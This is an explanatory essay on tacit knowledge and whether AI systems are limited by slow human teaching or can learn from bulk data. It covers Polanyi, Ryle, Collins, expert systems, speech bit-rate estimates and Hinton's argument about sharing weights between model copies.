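# Human teaching, bulk data and tacit knowledge: how much AI can learn without being told

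## What tacit knowledge is, and how people and machines learn

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person shows in what they do but has not put into words, or cannot. Riding a bicycle is the standard example. Most cyclists, if asked how they stay upright, will talk about balance or keeping up speed. Few can state the physical rule, which is to steer towards the side the bicycle is tipping to, along a curve whose radius depends on the speed and the angle of lean, yet they roughly follow it whenever they ride. Explicit knowledge is knowledge that someone has stated in words, formulas or diagrams that another person can use.

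The distinction matters for artificial intelligence because for decades programmers could make a computer do only what they could spell out. If no cyclist can explain how to balance, a programmer would struggle to write the instructions. But children learn to ride without the explanation, and AI systems now learn most of what they do from examples. Writers disagree about whether a machine could pick up a skill that nobody can explain. Some think that much human know-how is tacit and that the rest passes slowly from person to person, so they expect AI to acquire working knowledge slowly or never. Others reply that machines can learn without a teacher, from huge records of what people wrote and did. Both camps take their vocabulary from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy.

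### Polanyi's cyclist

A cyclist may have no idea how balancing works, or a wrong idea, and still ride perfectly well. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, drew on this example to distinguish two ways of knowing a thing. A person can attend to it, or rely on an awareness of it while attending to something else. The cyclist attends to the road and relies on many small muscular adjustments. Polanyi called the knowledge a person relies on tacit, insofar as the person cannot say what its particulars are. Someone who attends to the particulars and reasons from them replaces tacit knowing, to that extent, with explicit inference, and usually does worse as a result, as when a batsman watches the bat instead of the ball and misses the stroke.

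Polanyi saw tacit and explicit knowledge as connected rather than as two separate stores. Gulick's *Glossary of Polanyi's Terminology* defines explicit knowing as focused, articulate and conscious, but always rooted in tacit knowing. A reader can't use a sentence without understanding it, and Polanyi thought all understanding was tacit.

Polanyi used a 1949 experiment to argue that people can know things they cannot tell. The psychologists Lazarus and McCleary showed people a series of nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects soon showed signs of expecting a shock when those syllables appeared, but when questioned, they could not identify them. The experimenters had the list, so the same knowledge can be tacit for one person and explicit for another. Even if a skilled performer cannot state something they know, someone else may be able to.

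Balancing a bicycle, for example, follows a rule that Polanyi (1964) himself stated in *The Structure of Tacit-Knowing*, a lecture at Duke University: the radius of the curve should be proportional to the square of the speed divided by the imbalance. Wertheim (2007), in *Bicycle stability in no-hands riding*, gives the formula as R = v² / (g sin A), where R is the radius, v the speed, g the acceleration due to gravity and A the angle of lean. At 5 metres per second and a lean of 5 degrees, the rider needs a curve with a radius of about 29 metres. At half the speed the radius is about 7 metres, which is why a slow bicycle needs such sharp corrections.

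Polanyi thought that this true statement would not help a beginner, and he had an even better example. Spectacles that swap left and right leave the wearer unable to walk across a room. The wearer knows the complete solution in words, that what appears on the right is on the left, but cannot apply it fast enough for it to be useful. The psychologist George Stratton, who tried inverting spectacles in the 1890s, could find his way about after eight days of practice in wearing them.

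A correct outside description of a skill may not be the procedure that the skilled person follows. The formula describes the path of a balanced bicycle, but riders probably do not compute it. Recordings of blindfolded riders on a bicycle without the usual self-steadying features suggest that they turn the handlebars according to how fast the bicycle is tipping, after a short delay, and add brief pushes to control the lean.

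### Knowing how and knowing that

The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle had reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. In *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1945), Ryle imagined a clever chess player teaching a stupid one every rule and maxim there is. The stupid player may memorise them all and still play badly, through failing to see which maxim fits the position or how to apply it. Adding a maxim about how to apply maxims leaves the same problem, since the player has to apply that one too, and so on without end. Ryle concluded that knowing how to do something is different from knowing that something is so.

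Ryle held that it is always possible in principle to state why a skilled person tends to succeed, but that the practice comes before the rules. People reasoned soundly before Aristotle, for example, and logicians later extracted the rules from their reasoning. Ryle's view implies that someone could master every line of a true, even complete, manual and still be unable to perform the skill.

Stanley and Williamson (2001) argued in *Knowing How* that knowing how to do something is a kind of knowing that something is true. In the simplest version of such a view, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*, knowing how to swim is knowing, of some way of swimming, that it is a way to swim. Defenders answer Ryle's regress by pointing out that people often act on facts without first thinking about them. Someone leaving a room, for example, uses the knowledge that turning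 the knob opens the door without thinking about it. In *Know How*, Stanley (2011) argues that factual knowledge and skill seem far apart because people wrongly assume that knowing a fact is by nature contemplative.

Glick, in *Practical modes of presentation*, presses the obvious objection that a person could know that a certain way is a way to swim and still not know how to swim. For example, a pupil may watch a swimmer, correctly believe an instructor who says that this is how to swim, and still be unable to do it. Stanley and Williamson's side usually replies that the pupil knows this fact only by observation, whereas the skill requires grasping it under a "practical mode of presentation". Critics complain that this phrase reintroduces know-how under another name. The philosopher Carlotta Pavese has tried to explain it by comparison with a computer program, which breaks a task down into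 the smallest operations that the system can already execute. On her account, to represent swimming practically is to represent it as a sequence of things one can already do.

Even if skill is knowledge of facts, as Stanley and Williamson hold, writing the facts down may not pass on the skill, because the words may convey a fact without the practical grasp of it. A manual therefore falls short on their account much as it does on Ryle's. Pavese's version is more specific about when instructions work. They pass on a skill only when they end in steps that the learner can carry out. A recipe that calls for folding in egg whites works for a cook who can fold. Learners differ in the steps they can carry out. No person can turn the handlebars four degrees within a tenth of a second on instruction, but a motor can, so a formula that is useless to a child may work for a machine.

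### Why knowledge stays unwritten

The sociologist Harry Collins divided tacit knowledge into three kinds, according to why nobody has written it down. *Relational* tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could state but have not, because they are keeping it secret, never noticed that anyone needed it, or had no time. An example is the reason behind a particular design choice in a laboratory. *Can AI Make Scientific Breakthroughs?*, by Georgescu and Narayanamurti, describes such things as information that nobody bothered to record, although there was no intrinsic barrier to doing so. *Somatic* tacit knowledge is skill held in the body, such as balancing on a bicycle. *Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a social group, and people gain it by taking part in the group's life. Collins's example is cycling through a busy city, which requires knowing what drivers there expect and when a glance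 means "after you". These conventions differ from country to country and change over time.

Only relational knowledge is unwritten by accident, and people could write it down if a policy changed or they had the time. Somatic knowledge goes untold because of how human bodies and brains work. Collins held that the physics of cycling can be fully explained, but that people cannot calculate fast enough to ride by it. No one person holds all of a group's collective knowledge, so no one person can write it all out. Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues (2026) summarise Collins's forecasts in *Where Polanyi Meets Galois*: relational knowledge can become explicit, somatic knowledge can do so in the sense that a machine may reproduce it, and collective knowledge will not in the foreseeable future.

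Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, thinks that Collins underestimated how hard it is to make bodily skill explicit. When a butcher cuts up an ox, the best wrist angle depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade has gone, which depends on the force applied before. Cheng argues that no list of if-then rules can capture quantities that all depend on one another continuously, however fast someone can read it. This is a fair point about if-then rules, but equations can state continuous dependence, as the bicycle formula does.

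### Polanyi's paradox and the machine that learns

Polanyi (1966) wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* that "we can know more than we can tell." The economist David Autor named this observation Polanyi's paradox in a 2014 paper on employment and used it to explain which work computers had taken over. A conventional program follows steps that a programmer has written, so it can replace a worker only where somebody understands the steps well enough to write them. Computers could therefore do bookkeeping and repetitive assembly, but not clean a cluttered room, which people find easy, or win over a client. Autor thought this helped to explain why middle-wage clerical and production jobs had shrunk while employment grew at both ends of the pay scale. He also thought engineers could get around the paradox, either by simplifying the surroundings until crude rules are enough, as they do for factory robots,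 or by having the machine infer the rules from examples.

The builders of the expert systems of the 1980s interviewed specialists and encoded their answers as if-then rules. Cheng recounts that this worked in some narrow fields but failed as a general method, and infers that no set of readable rules could ever match what is valuable in today's language models. The failure does not establish this, because it shows the limits of the rules that specialists managed to state in interviews, not of the rules that others might extract later.

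Learning from examples is easiest to see with the bicycle. An engineer could program a motor to steer by the stated formula, or could collect examples instead by fitting sensors to ordinary bicycles and recording the speed, lean and handlebar angle many times a second while people ride. A neural network, which is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights, takes the speed and lean and predicts how the handlebars will move next. A training procedure compares the prediction with what the rider did and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. If the recordings are good enough, the network learns to steer much as the riders did, although nobody, including the riders, has told it the rule.

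This is imitation learning, in which a system learns to reproduce recorded demonstrations. In reinforcement learning, the system makes its own attempts and receives a score for each, such as the number of seconds before the bicycle falls over. The AI pioneer Herbert Simon defended the logic of this approach against Polanyi, who had argued that even seeing a good problem takes some tacit foreknowledge of the solution. Simon replied that it is enough to have a test for recognising solutions, a source of candidates and some rules of thumb that can be stated. Chuma and colleagues object that in the game-playing and theorem-proving systems since built on this plan, the sense of which candidates are worth trying is stored in learned weights that no one has stated. They are right about where it is stored, but the example supports Simon on whether machines can acquire such a sense.

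Language models learn from text, and the bit is the unit for measuring how much they learn. One bit is the information gained from the answer to a yes/no question when both answers were equally likely. Three such answers can identify one of eight equally likely possibilities, so learning which one occurred gives three bits. An outcome of probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits, so more predictable outcomes carry less information. Confirming something already 99% certain gives about a seventieth of a bit. Bits do not measure importance, so a fair coin toss and a murder verdict that was equally likely to go either way each carry one bit.

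In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a language model processes a vast body of text split into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each point it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Take the sentence "The bicycle tipped to the left, so she steered to the left." If the model gives the final "left" a probability of one in eight, the word carries three bits for that model. The training procedure then adjusts the weights to make the right token likelier, and when the probability reaches one half, the word carries only one bit. Training repeats this over trillions of tokens with the single aim of lowering the average number of bits per token. Weights that encode something about bicycles or arithmetic help lower that average. Cheng notes that no theory predicted how much reasoning and organised knowledge would come from such a simple target, and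 engineers found out by trying it.

### Speed, records and learning without being told

Arguments about AI and tacit knowledge often confuse three questions: how fast people can tell others what they know, whether anyone has recorded it, and whether a learner can pick it up from a record that does not state it.

The speed of telling limits learning when only one person has the knowledge and words are enough to convey it. It matters little for learning to ride a bicycle, because Polanyi's rule for keeping balance takes ten seconds to say and a beginner who hears it still can't ride. A trade secret may also take ten seconds to tell, but no public record contains it, so a machine that has read every published page must still work it out afresh or get it from someone who knows.

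A model can learn rules from text that does not state them. For example, most fluent English speakers cannot give the rules for ordering adjectives, but their writing follows those rules, and a model trained on it learns to follow them too. Apprentices have always learned in a similar way. Gulick quotes Polanyi as saying that an apprentice who watches and copies a master absorbs the rules of the craft without noticing, including rules the master could not state.

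Much then depends on what the record captures. Even a thousand cyclists' memoirs, for example, would not include the angles of the handlebars. Polanyi tells the story of Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who spied for the Soviet Union. His interrogators showed him photographs of a suspected accomplice called Gold, and Fuchs hesitated. He recognised Gold only when they played him a film of Gold walking about.

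## The view that slow human teaching limits what AI can know

Some writers expect AI to acquire working knowledge slowly because people hold most of that knowledge and cannot pass it on quickly. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Acting well in any field takes a great deal of knowledge specific to that field, and general intelligence is no substitute for it.
2. Most of this knowledge is in people's heads or in private files.
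3. People pass on what they know slowly.
4. So AI will gain this knowledge slowly, however fast it computes.

An engineer who has looked after the machines at one paper mill for 40 years knows which pump sticks in damp weather, which machine's bearings wear out early and how a roller sounds a week before it fails. An AI system that had read every textbook on papermaking would know none of this, and a faster computer would not help. The system would have to ask her, and it could learn only as fast as she could explain.

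The conclusion does not quite follow, because the system might instead learn from the mill's repair records or by running the machines and observing the results. The argument therefore also needs the assumption that such methods are unavailable or just as slow. Its best-known defenders each accept some parts of the argument and omit or even reject others.

### Textbooks and trade secrets

The journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks that chess has misled people about AI. He explained why in *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*, published in his newsletter Understanding AI in 2023. He was responding to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who warned in *Superintelligence* (2014) that machines might far surpass people at almost every mental task, as they had at chess, and then take over the world. Chess has simple, fixed rules and both players can see the whole position, so better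 algorithms and more computing power can always produce a stronger program. Lee argues that inventing a technology or running an organisation depends at least as much on knowledge.

Lee imagines a student who reaches the frontier of physics after reading 20 textbooks. Reading 200 would not give her a superhuman understanding, because the other 180 mostly repeat what she already knows. He expects AI systems to level off near human performance on many tasks for the same reason. He accepts that language models need far more text than a student does, and attributes this to their learning slowly and having to see a fact many times. He thinks later models may learn from fewer documents, but even a perfect reader would run out of new material.

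This argument is persuasive for fields that require new observations, such as experimental physics, but less so where a machine can check its own answers. A chess program can improve by playing against itself, and a computer can check a mathematical proof, so an AI system can go beyond the most advanced mathematics textbook without further teaching. The extra 180 books might also cover other subjects. A machine can read 20 textbooks in each of a hundred fields, which no student has time to do.

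Lee would probably answer that knowledge does not carry over between fields. A company can move its computer chips from one problem to another, but knowing a lot about French literature will not help it design rockets. He therefore expects rocket companies to build the best AI for rockets and chip companies the best AI for chips, with no single system dominating. He adds that armed forces are unlikely to tell a rogue AI what they know about making weapons. But French literature and rocket design have unusually little in common. Chemistry is useful for rocket fuel and metallurgy for rocket engines, and a system that had learned chemistry, metallurgy and rocket design could combine them. Lee's point about secrecy is stronger, since a company that keeps its test results private has an advantage over any outsider, however much the outsider has read.

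Lee had made a similar case at Vox in 2014. As Electronic Design's *Robots will not achieve world domination* (2014) reported, he imagined locking a brilliant English speaker in a room with stacks of books about Chinese. He argued that the reader would never become fluent without talking to Chinese speakers and picking up shades of meaning and social conventions. More generally, he thought that most of the information needed to solve hard problems "isn't written down anywhere". Language models now write fluent Chinese, which weakens the example, but they learned it mainly from text that Chinese speakers wrote for one another. That text follows many conventions that Lee's books about the language would not have stated.

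Lee has since conceded that AI may eventually surpass people at almost all mental tasks, but he disagrees with Bostrom about how, and how quickly, this would happen. He accepts that skill takes specific knowledge and that much of it is private. His explanation for the delays relies on owners keeping their knowledge to themselves and on the need to test inventions in the real world, rather than on how slowly people talk.

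### Hayek and the man on the spot

Lee took the idea of scattered knowledge from the economist Friedrich Hayek. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued against planning whole economies centrally. He granted that a well-chosen committee of experts could have the best scientific knowledge, but argued that it would lack knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". His examples include a shipper who makes a living by filling cargo ships that would otherwise sail half empty, and someone who knows of an idle machine.

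Hayek thought that reports sent to a central planner would leave out details that mattered. To compile statistics, officials have to lump together things that differ in location or quality, and those differences may decide what someone ought to do. Circumstances also keep changing. He concluded that decisions should be left to the "man on the spot", who knows the local facts and can act on them at once.

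That person still needs some news from elsewhere, and Hayek thought that prices supplied it. If a source of tin fails somewhere in the world, the price rises and tens of thousands of people use less tin. Hardly any of them know why, but the higher price is all the information they need. Hayek accepted that good decisions take specific knowledge and that this knowledge is scattered. But he did not think slow communication was the whole problem, because a very short message can be enough to coordinate people without passing on what any of them knows.

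Some of his objection was specific to the paperwork of 1945. A database can record the location and condition of each machine instead of lumping them together, and a shipping company's booking system now lists the half-empty ships. His argument still holds for facts that nobody has entered. The mill engineer may never have told anyone that the pump sticks in damp weather, because she just frees it herself.

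### Copying what others know

*Limits to Learning*, an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, also doubts how much intelligence alone can achieve, and bases its argument on human evolution. It claims that individual people are barely cleverer than chimpanzees, and that they do better because they constantly imitate one another and so accumulate discoveries over many generations. For example, even brilliant Romans never came up with the Hindu-Arabic numerals that make arithmetic easy, and Europe got them only when scholars brought them in from Arabic texts.

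The essay divides learning into a fast stage, in which a learner copies what others have worked out, and a slow stage of trial and error once there is nothing left to copy. It argues that AI faces the same two stages, with pretraining as the copying. AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game go, overtook centuries of human play within days because it could generate as many practice games as it liked, but there is no such unlimited supply of practice in the real world. Readers who would rather have the next fifty years of research papers today than an IQ of 200 will probably find the essay's main point convincing.

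This supports the first premise, that intelligence cannot substitute for knowledge, but it contradicts the third. If copying is the fast stage, AI should quickly learn what people already know and slow down only when it needs new knowledge. The essay therefore treats large groups of AI systems, which could build up their own culture, as a real danger to humanity.

The comparison with chimpanzees also counts against the claim that data limits how much a learner can know. Chimpanzees raised in human homes have not learned to talk, although they heard much of what a child hears. The essay explains such differences by people's inborn urge to imitate. If that is right, two learners can get very different amounts from the same surroundings, and a machine might get more from human culture than people do.

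David Hugh-Jones gives a more recent version of this view in *Training AI will take longer than you think* (Wyclif's Dust, 2025). He thinks neural networks could probably do anything people can do, given the right training. Text from the internet made language models fairly good at many things at once because it covers many subjects. But he argues that learning to do a job well takes practice on that job's own tasks, and examples of these are scarce and expensive. Tacit knowledge may also not carry over from one job to another. A good lawyer's unwritten skills may be of little use to a doctor, and a town planner in Leeds may have to relearn a good deal in Bristol. Hugh-Jones therefore expects AI to master one field after another in "a slow grind".

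Hugh-Jones's main evidence is that people spend years specialising and do not easily switch fields. That is some reason to expect the same of machines, but a person who moves from law to medicine has to start again alone, whereas a company can copy a trained system and train the copy further. Hugh-Jones himself says that little is known about how far tacit knowledge carries over from one setting to another.

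### Expert systems and Cyc

Programmers have tried teaching machines by telling them things, and it was slow. The computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum, who helped invent expert systems at Stanford, believed that a program's power came more from specific knowledge than from clever reasoning. By the late 1970s he described getting that knowledge from specialists as the main bottleneck in applied AI. A programmer, called a knowledge engineer, would interview a specialist, write rules from the answers and run them on real cases. The specialist would point out the mistakes, and the two would start again.

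Peter Jackson's textbook *Introduction to Expert Systems* estimates that interviewing experts yields two to five rules a day. MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s that advised doctors on blood infections, had about 500 rules. At Jackson's rate, collecting them would take 100 to 250 working days.

Douglas Lenat began a far larger attempt, Cyc, in 1984. He wanted to write down common sense, the kind of knowledge that encyclopedias leave out, such as the fact that a person cannot be in two places at once. In 1986 he estimated that the job would take 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. By 2017 Cyc held about 24.5 million rules and facts and had taken well over 1,000 person-years. Lenat had hoped that it would soon know enough to learn the rest by reading, but people were still adding to it by hand decades later.

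These projects are the best historical evidence that teaching machines is slow, but the speed of speech had little to do with it. A specialist can dictate five 30-word rules in a minute. Most of the time was spent working out what the rules were, because specialists often did not know how they reached their decisions, and interviewers had to learn the subject before they could ask useful questions.

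A 1980 experiment on diagnosing soybean diseases suggested an alternative to interviewing experts. At the University of Illinois, Ryszard Michalski and Richard Chilausky obtained one set of rules by questioning a plant pathologist, and had a program derive another from about 300 descriptions of diseased plants, each labelled with the correct diagnosis. When they tested both sets on several hundred other plants, the pathologist's rules ranked the right disease first about 72% of the time, and the program's rules about 97%. Experts still had to supply the diagnoses, but they did not have to explain them. The problem was narrow, and people had already decided which features of a plant to record. Even so, the result counts against the assumption that a machine can get an expert's knowledge only by being told.

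### How fast people pass on information

Speech does have a speed limit, and researchers have measured it. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, begin with an expert typist who copies out a manuscript at 120 words a minute. English text is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit on average, so the typist's rate is:

2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second.

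The calculation ignores how hard the typist strikes each key, because that doesn't affect the text. Meister told The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, that 10 bits amounts to choosing among roughly 1,000 different strings of letters each second. Typists slow down sharply when copying random letters, which suggests that they can reach 120 words a minute only because ordinary text is predictable.

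Speech is slightly faster. At 160 words a minute, the recommended pace for narrating a lesson in English, the same calculation gives about 13 bits per second. Readers take in 28 to 45 bits per second. The clumsiness of hands and mouths doesn't seem to be the only obstacle. One champion at solving Rubik's cubes blindfolded studied the cube for 5.5 seconds before covering his eyes. A cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ possible arrangements, or 65 bits, so he took it in at about 12 bits per second.

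A widely quoted figure for speech is three times higher, at roughly 39 bits per second. It comes from *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency*, for which Coupé, Oh and colleagues (2019) recorded 170 people reading short texts aloud in 17 languages, at an average of 6.63 syllables a second. Languages whose syllables carry less information, such as Spanish, tend to be spoken faster than those whose syllables carry more, such as Vietnamese. The range is 5 to 8 bits per syllable, according to *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates*, a summary from the French national research organisation CNRS. When the researchers multiplied speed by information per syllable, they got about the same rate for every language.

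The two figures differ mainly because they rest on different assumptions about how much a listener remembers. Coupé and colleagues calculated how predictable a syllable is from the one before it in the same word, and ignored the rest of the sentence. Real listeners remember more than one syllable. "Protein" is a fairly rare word, but it is unsurprising at the end of a sentence about why people should eat more fish.

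Bergey and DeDeo (2024), in *From "um" to "yeah"*, took this into account by using a language model to estimate how likely each word was, given more than half a minute of the preceding conversation. In recordings of English conversation, the average word carried about 4 bits, and speakers produced about 13 bits per second. More than a tenth of the words carried less than half a bit. The true rate may be lower still, because people can also see each other's gestures and may predict conversation better than the model did. The figure of 13 is the better measure of how fast one person can tell another something new, since 39 includes much that an attentive listener could have guessed.

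Even a rate of 13 bits per second does not determine how fast knowledge passes between people. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds*, points out that a short sentence can convey a great deal when speaker and listener share a language, a history and a situation. If the mill engineer tells a colleague "it's the pump again", the colleague knows what has happened and which tools to fetch. A stranger would learn almost nothing from the same words. An AI system that already knew a lot about pumps could therefore learn more from an hour with her than a beginner could.

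Connecting the engineer directly to a computer, so that she need not talk, might not make her teaching faster. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Scientific American that conscious thought seems to have a natural speed limit, which neural engineering may be unable to overcome. Jiang is more cautious, saying that implanted electrodes could save people the effort of moving and reduce errors, but that they would still have to decide what to express, which may be the slow part. Every existing measurement comes from people using their ordinary bodies, so nobody knows whether they think faster than they speak.

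### What the body does without telling

The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei objected that such estimates leave out most of what the nervous system does. He told The New York Times (2024) that people use unconscious signals to stand, walk and recover from a trip, and that counting these would give "a vastly higher bit rate". He and Andrew Pruszynski developed the objection in a 2025 commentary, *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second*. For conscious tasks, however, Sauerbrei called the argument behind the estimates "pretty airtight".

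The disagreement is partly about what to count. When someone turns one face of a Rubik's cube, Zheng and Meister count the choice of face but not the adjustments of grip and muscle that carry it out, because these do not change the move. Teaching by speech is a conscious task, so the objection does not affect the figure of 13 bits per second.

If an engineer's hands use far more information than her voice can carry, she can describe only a small part of what she does when she tightens a bolt by feel. This partly supports the view that slow teaching limits what AI can know. But a high rate of signals does not mean there is much to learn. A cyclist, for example, makes corrections throughout a ride, but the rule for keeping balance can be written in one line.

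Apprentices learn to tighten a bolt by feel through watching and practising, much as people learn to ride a bicycle, so the speed of speech hardly matters. A machine would need recordings or practice of its own, and the argument for slow progress would have to show that learning this way is slow too.

### Forty years of talk

Suppose the mill engineer talked nonstop through every working hour of a 40-year career. At 2,000 hours a year, she would speak for 80,000 hours, or 2.9 × 10⁸ seconds. At 13 bits per second, that comes to about 3.7 × 10⁹ bits, just under half a gigabyte. Even at 39 bits per second, it would be only 1.4 gigabytes. High-definition video takes about 5 million bits per second, according to the New York Times, so a streaming service sends half a gigabyte in about thirteen minutes.

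At the narrator's pace, she would have spoken about 770 million words. Much of this would be repetition and small talk, and it would leave out whatever she could show but not put into words. An apprentice would need 40 years to hear it all at that speed. A computer could process the transcript far faster, so the slow step is her speaking.

Many people can together say more than one person can in the same time. If a thousand papermaking engineers each talked for 80 hours, or two working weeks, they would produce as many words as she did in her whole career. They could pass on most of the trade's common knowledge, but none of them has worked at her mill, so they don't know about the pump.

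## The view that AI can learn from bulk data without being taught

An AI company does not need to interview a thousand papermaking engineers if enough of them have already written down what they know. Engineers publish handbooks, file patents and argue on forums about broken machines, and a computer can process all of it. On this view, the speed of human speech hardly matters, because millions of people have already been explaining what they know at the same time, mostly for other human readers.

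### Thirty-five thousand careers

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V4-Pro model on 33 trillion tokens, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The mill engineer's 40 years of talk came to about 3.7 × 10⁹ bits, at one bit per character. On the same measure, with about four characters to a token, DeepSeek's training text comes to:

33 × 10¹² tokens × 4 characters × 1 bit = 1.3 × 10¹⁴ bits.

That is about 35,000 of her careers. Someone reading without a break at 45 bits per second, the top of the range for people, would need more than 90,000 years to read it all.

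Four characters per token is a rule of thumb. *Manacá-1B* (2026), which describes a Brazilian Portuguese model, uses it, and *What Survives a Loop?* (2026) assumes 0.24 tokens per byte of prose, or roughly 4.2 characters per token in English. But developers divide text into tokens in different ways. In Motif 3, a model with extra training in Korean, a single token can span several words. *Motif 3* (2026) reports 12.5 trillion tokens of training text, which would be more than 15 trillion under any of the other schemes it compares. Fifteen trillion ordinary tokens would be about 16,000 careers. DeepSeek's text also includes computer code and many languages, for which one bit per character may be well off. The true figure could be 20,000 careers or 60,000, but no plausible correction would reduce it to a few hundred.

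Even if only one token in 10,000 of this text came from writing about papermaking, the model would still get more than three careers' worth, from people who had worked at many different mills.

At a panel held by CBMM (2023), a research centre at MIT, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, compared the internet to coal and oil. He said that without those fuels, the Industrial Revolution would have had to jump straight to nuclear or solar power. Researchers had once debated whether AI would need a body or a simulated world to form abstract concepts. Hassabis thought the internet had offered another way, because it held more information than anyone had realised.

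### Sharing what each copy learns

A skilled papermaker has to train every apprentice separately. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, argues in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* that computers don't have this limit, and that this is why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person.

His argument starts from the fact that a network's weights are a list of numbers. Any suitable computer can hold the same list and run the same network, so a company can make thousands of identical copies and give each one different text. Suppose that there are two copies, and that one particular weight stands at 2.4 in both. The first copy processes repair manuals, and the training procedure calculates that raising the weight to 2.5 would have improved its predictions. The second processes contracts, for which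 2.4 is about right. The computers exchange the two proposed changes, 0.1 and 0, and apply the average, so the weight becomes 2.45 in both copies. They do the same for every other weight. With n copies, the rule is:

new weight = old weight + (change 1 + change 2 + … + change n) / n.

The copies are identical again, and both now predict repair manuals slightly better, although only one has processed any. If each copy processes the same amount of text, the average points in the same direction as the change a single copy would have made after processing all of it. Thousands of machines can therefore divide up the text and produce one network that has learned from all of it. A company can then copy the finished weights as often as it likes without repeating the training, whereas a million people learning from the same textbook would each have to spend months reading it.

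Brains cannot share knowledge in this way. In an interview that The Singju Post transcribed in 2025, Hinton pointed out that no two brains have the same wiring, so a list of one brain's connection strengths would be useless to another. A teacher has to get pupils to imitate what the teacher says and does, and any knowledge the teacher has not passed on is lost when the teacher dies.

Hinton estimated in the same interview that a sentence carries about 100 bits, which fits 20 words at one bit per character. He said that people exchange perhaps 10 bits a second and digital copies trillions, which makes the copies billions of times better at sharing information. The University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, which summarizes his 2025 lecture, says "millions of times". In a 2026 interview excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, he said that copies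 with a trillion connections would exchange about a trillion bits each time they averaged their changes.

These figures count the numbers that pass between machines, most of which are not new knowledge. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights and processes at most 94.4 million tokens between updates. Those tokens contain about 380 million bits. A full set of weight changes, at 16 bits each, takes up 26 trillion bits, nearly 70,000 times as many. But the machines calculate the changes from the text and from weights that every copy already has, so they cannot contain more new information than the text did.

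Even so, the engineer would have to talk nonstop for about four working years to convey 380 million bits, and every copy of the model benefits from them in a single update. If the training run took three months, the model took in text at about 17 million bits per second, over a million times the rate of speech. So Hinton's "millions" is about right, but his "billions" is roughly a thousand times too high.

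Machines can also share what they learn without sending every number in full. DeepSeek halved the traffic for most of its weights by rounding the changes to 16 bits. In 2014, Microsoft researchers trained speech-recognition networks on machines sending one bit per weight, little more than "up" or "down", and lost almost no accuracy. In 2023, a Google DeepMind team used a method called DiLoCo, in which eight groups of machines trained separately for 500 steps at a time before exchanging changes. The resulting language model was as good as one trained with exchanges at every step. If developers can skip 499 out of 500 exchanges without harm, how many numbers the copies exchange is a poor guide to how much they learn from one another.

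Averaging also works only between copies of the same network. V4-Pro's weights cannot be averaged with those of the smaller V4-Flash, which has 284 billion weights. Averaging usually fails even for two networks of the same size if they started training from different random weights, because the weight at a given position in the list does a different job in each. Such networks are much like two brains, in that one can learn from the other only by imitating its output. Hinton calls this kind of education "slow and painful", but it is much less so for machines, which can produce and process millions of pages in a day.

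Sharing is most useful for skills that depend on having seen many cases. Kaj Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* reviews research suggesting that experts mostly recognise situations as similar to ones they have met before, an ability they acquire through practice with feedback. Weather forecasters become good at their job because they soon find out whether it rained. Clinical psychologists and parole officers get less useful feedback, and their judgements tend to be poor even after years of experience. One forecaster sees only one lifetime of weather, whereas copies of a network could learn from the records of every weather station. They would gain much less from parole officers' records, since pooling cases is of little use if nobody recorded the outcomes.

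Hinton also thinks that storing so much knowledge in so few connections forces a network to find what different things have in common. A human brain has about 100 trillion connections, while he estimated that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, had about one trillion. He asked GPT-4 why a compost heap is like an atom bomb. Its answer was that a hotter heap produces heat faster, just as a bomb with more neutrons produces neutrons faster, so both are chain reactions on very different scales. One good answer is weak evidence, because somebody may have made the same comparison online, but the arithmetic supports his general point. DeepSeek's training text contains about 80 bits for every weight in V4-Pro, and computers usually store a weight in 16 bits or fewer. The model cannot have memorised all the text, so it must have discarded much of it and found shorter ways to represent the rest.

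### The bitter lesson

In the late 1980s a group at IBM began building a program to translate French into English without giving it the rules of either language. The program learned from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which are published in both languages, by finding which English and French words tended to appear in matching passages. In its early years it performed about as well as Systran, a program that linguists had spent decades filling with rules. But linguists had to do more work to improve the rules, while the learning method could be improved with just more text and faster computers. In 2007 Google replaced Systran with a system that had learned from translated documents.

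Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, saw the same pattern throughout 70 years of AI research. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argued that general methods that exploit growing computing power, namely search and learning from data, win in the end, "and by a large margin". Chess programs that searched through enormous numbers of positions, for example, beat programs modelled on how masters think. General methods overtake as computing becomes far cheaper, but this takes slightly longer than a typical research project, so building in what experts know looks like the best way to make progress. The lesson is bitter because researchers have to watch a cruder method beat the knowledge they carefully encoded.

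Hinton recalled in *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, recorded in December 2024, that most people in AI used to think it hopeless for a neural network to learn everything from data. They thought the knowledge had to be innate or take the form of symbolic rules. The success of language models is strong evidence against this view. Cyc's staff spent decades entering common sense by hand, but language models picked up far more of it from text that nobody had written for that purpose.

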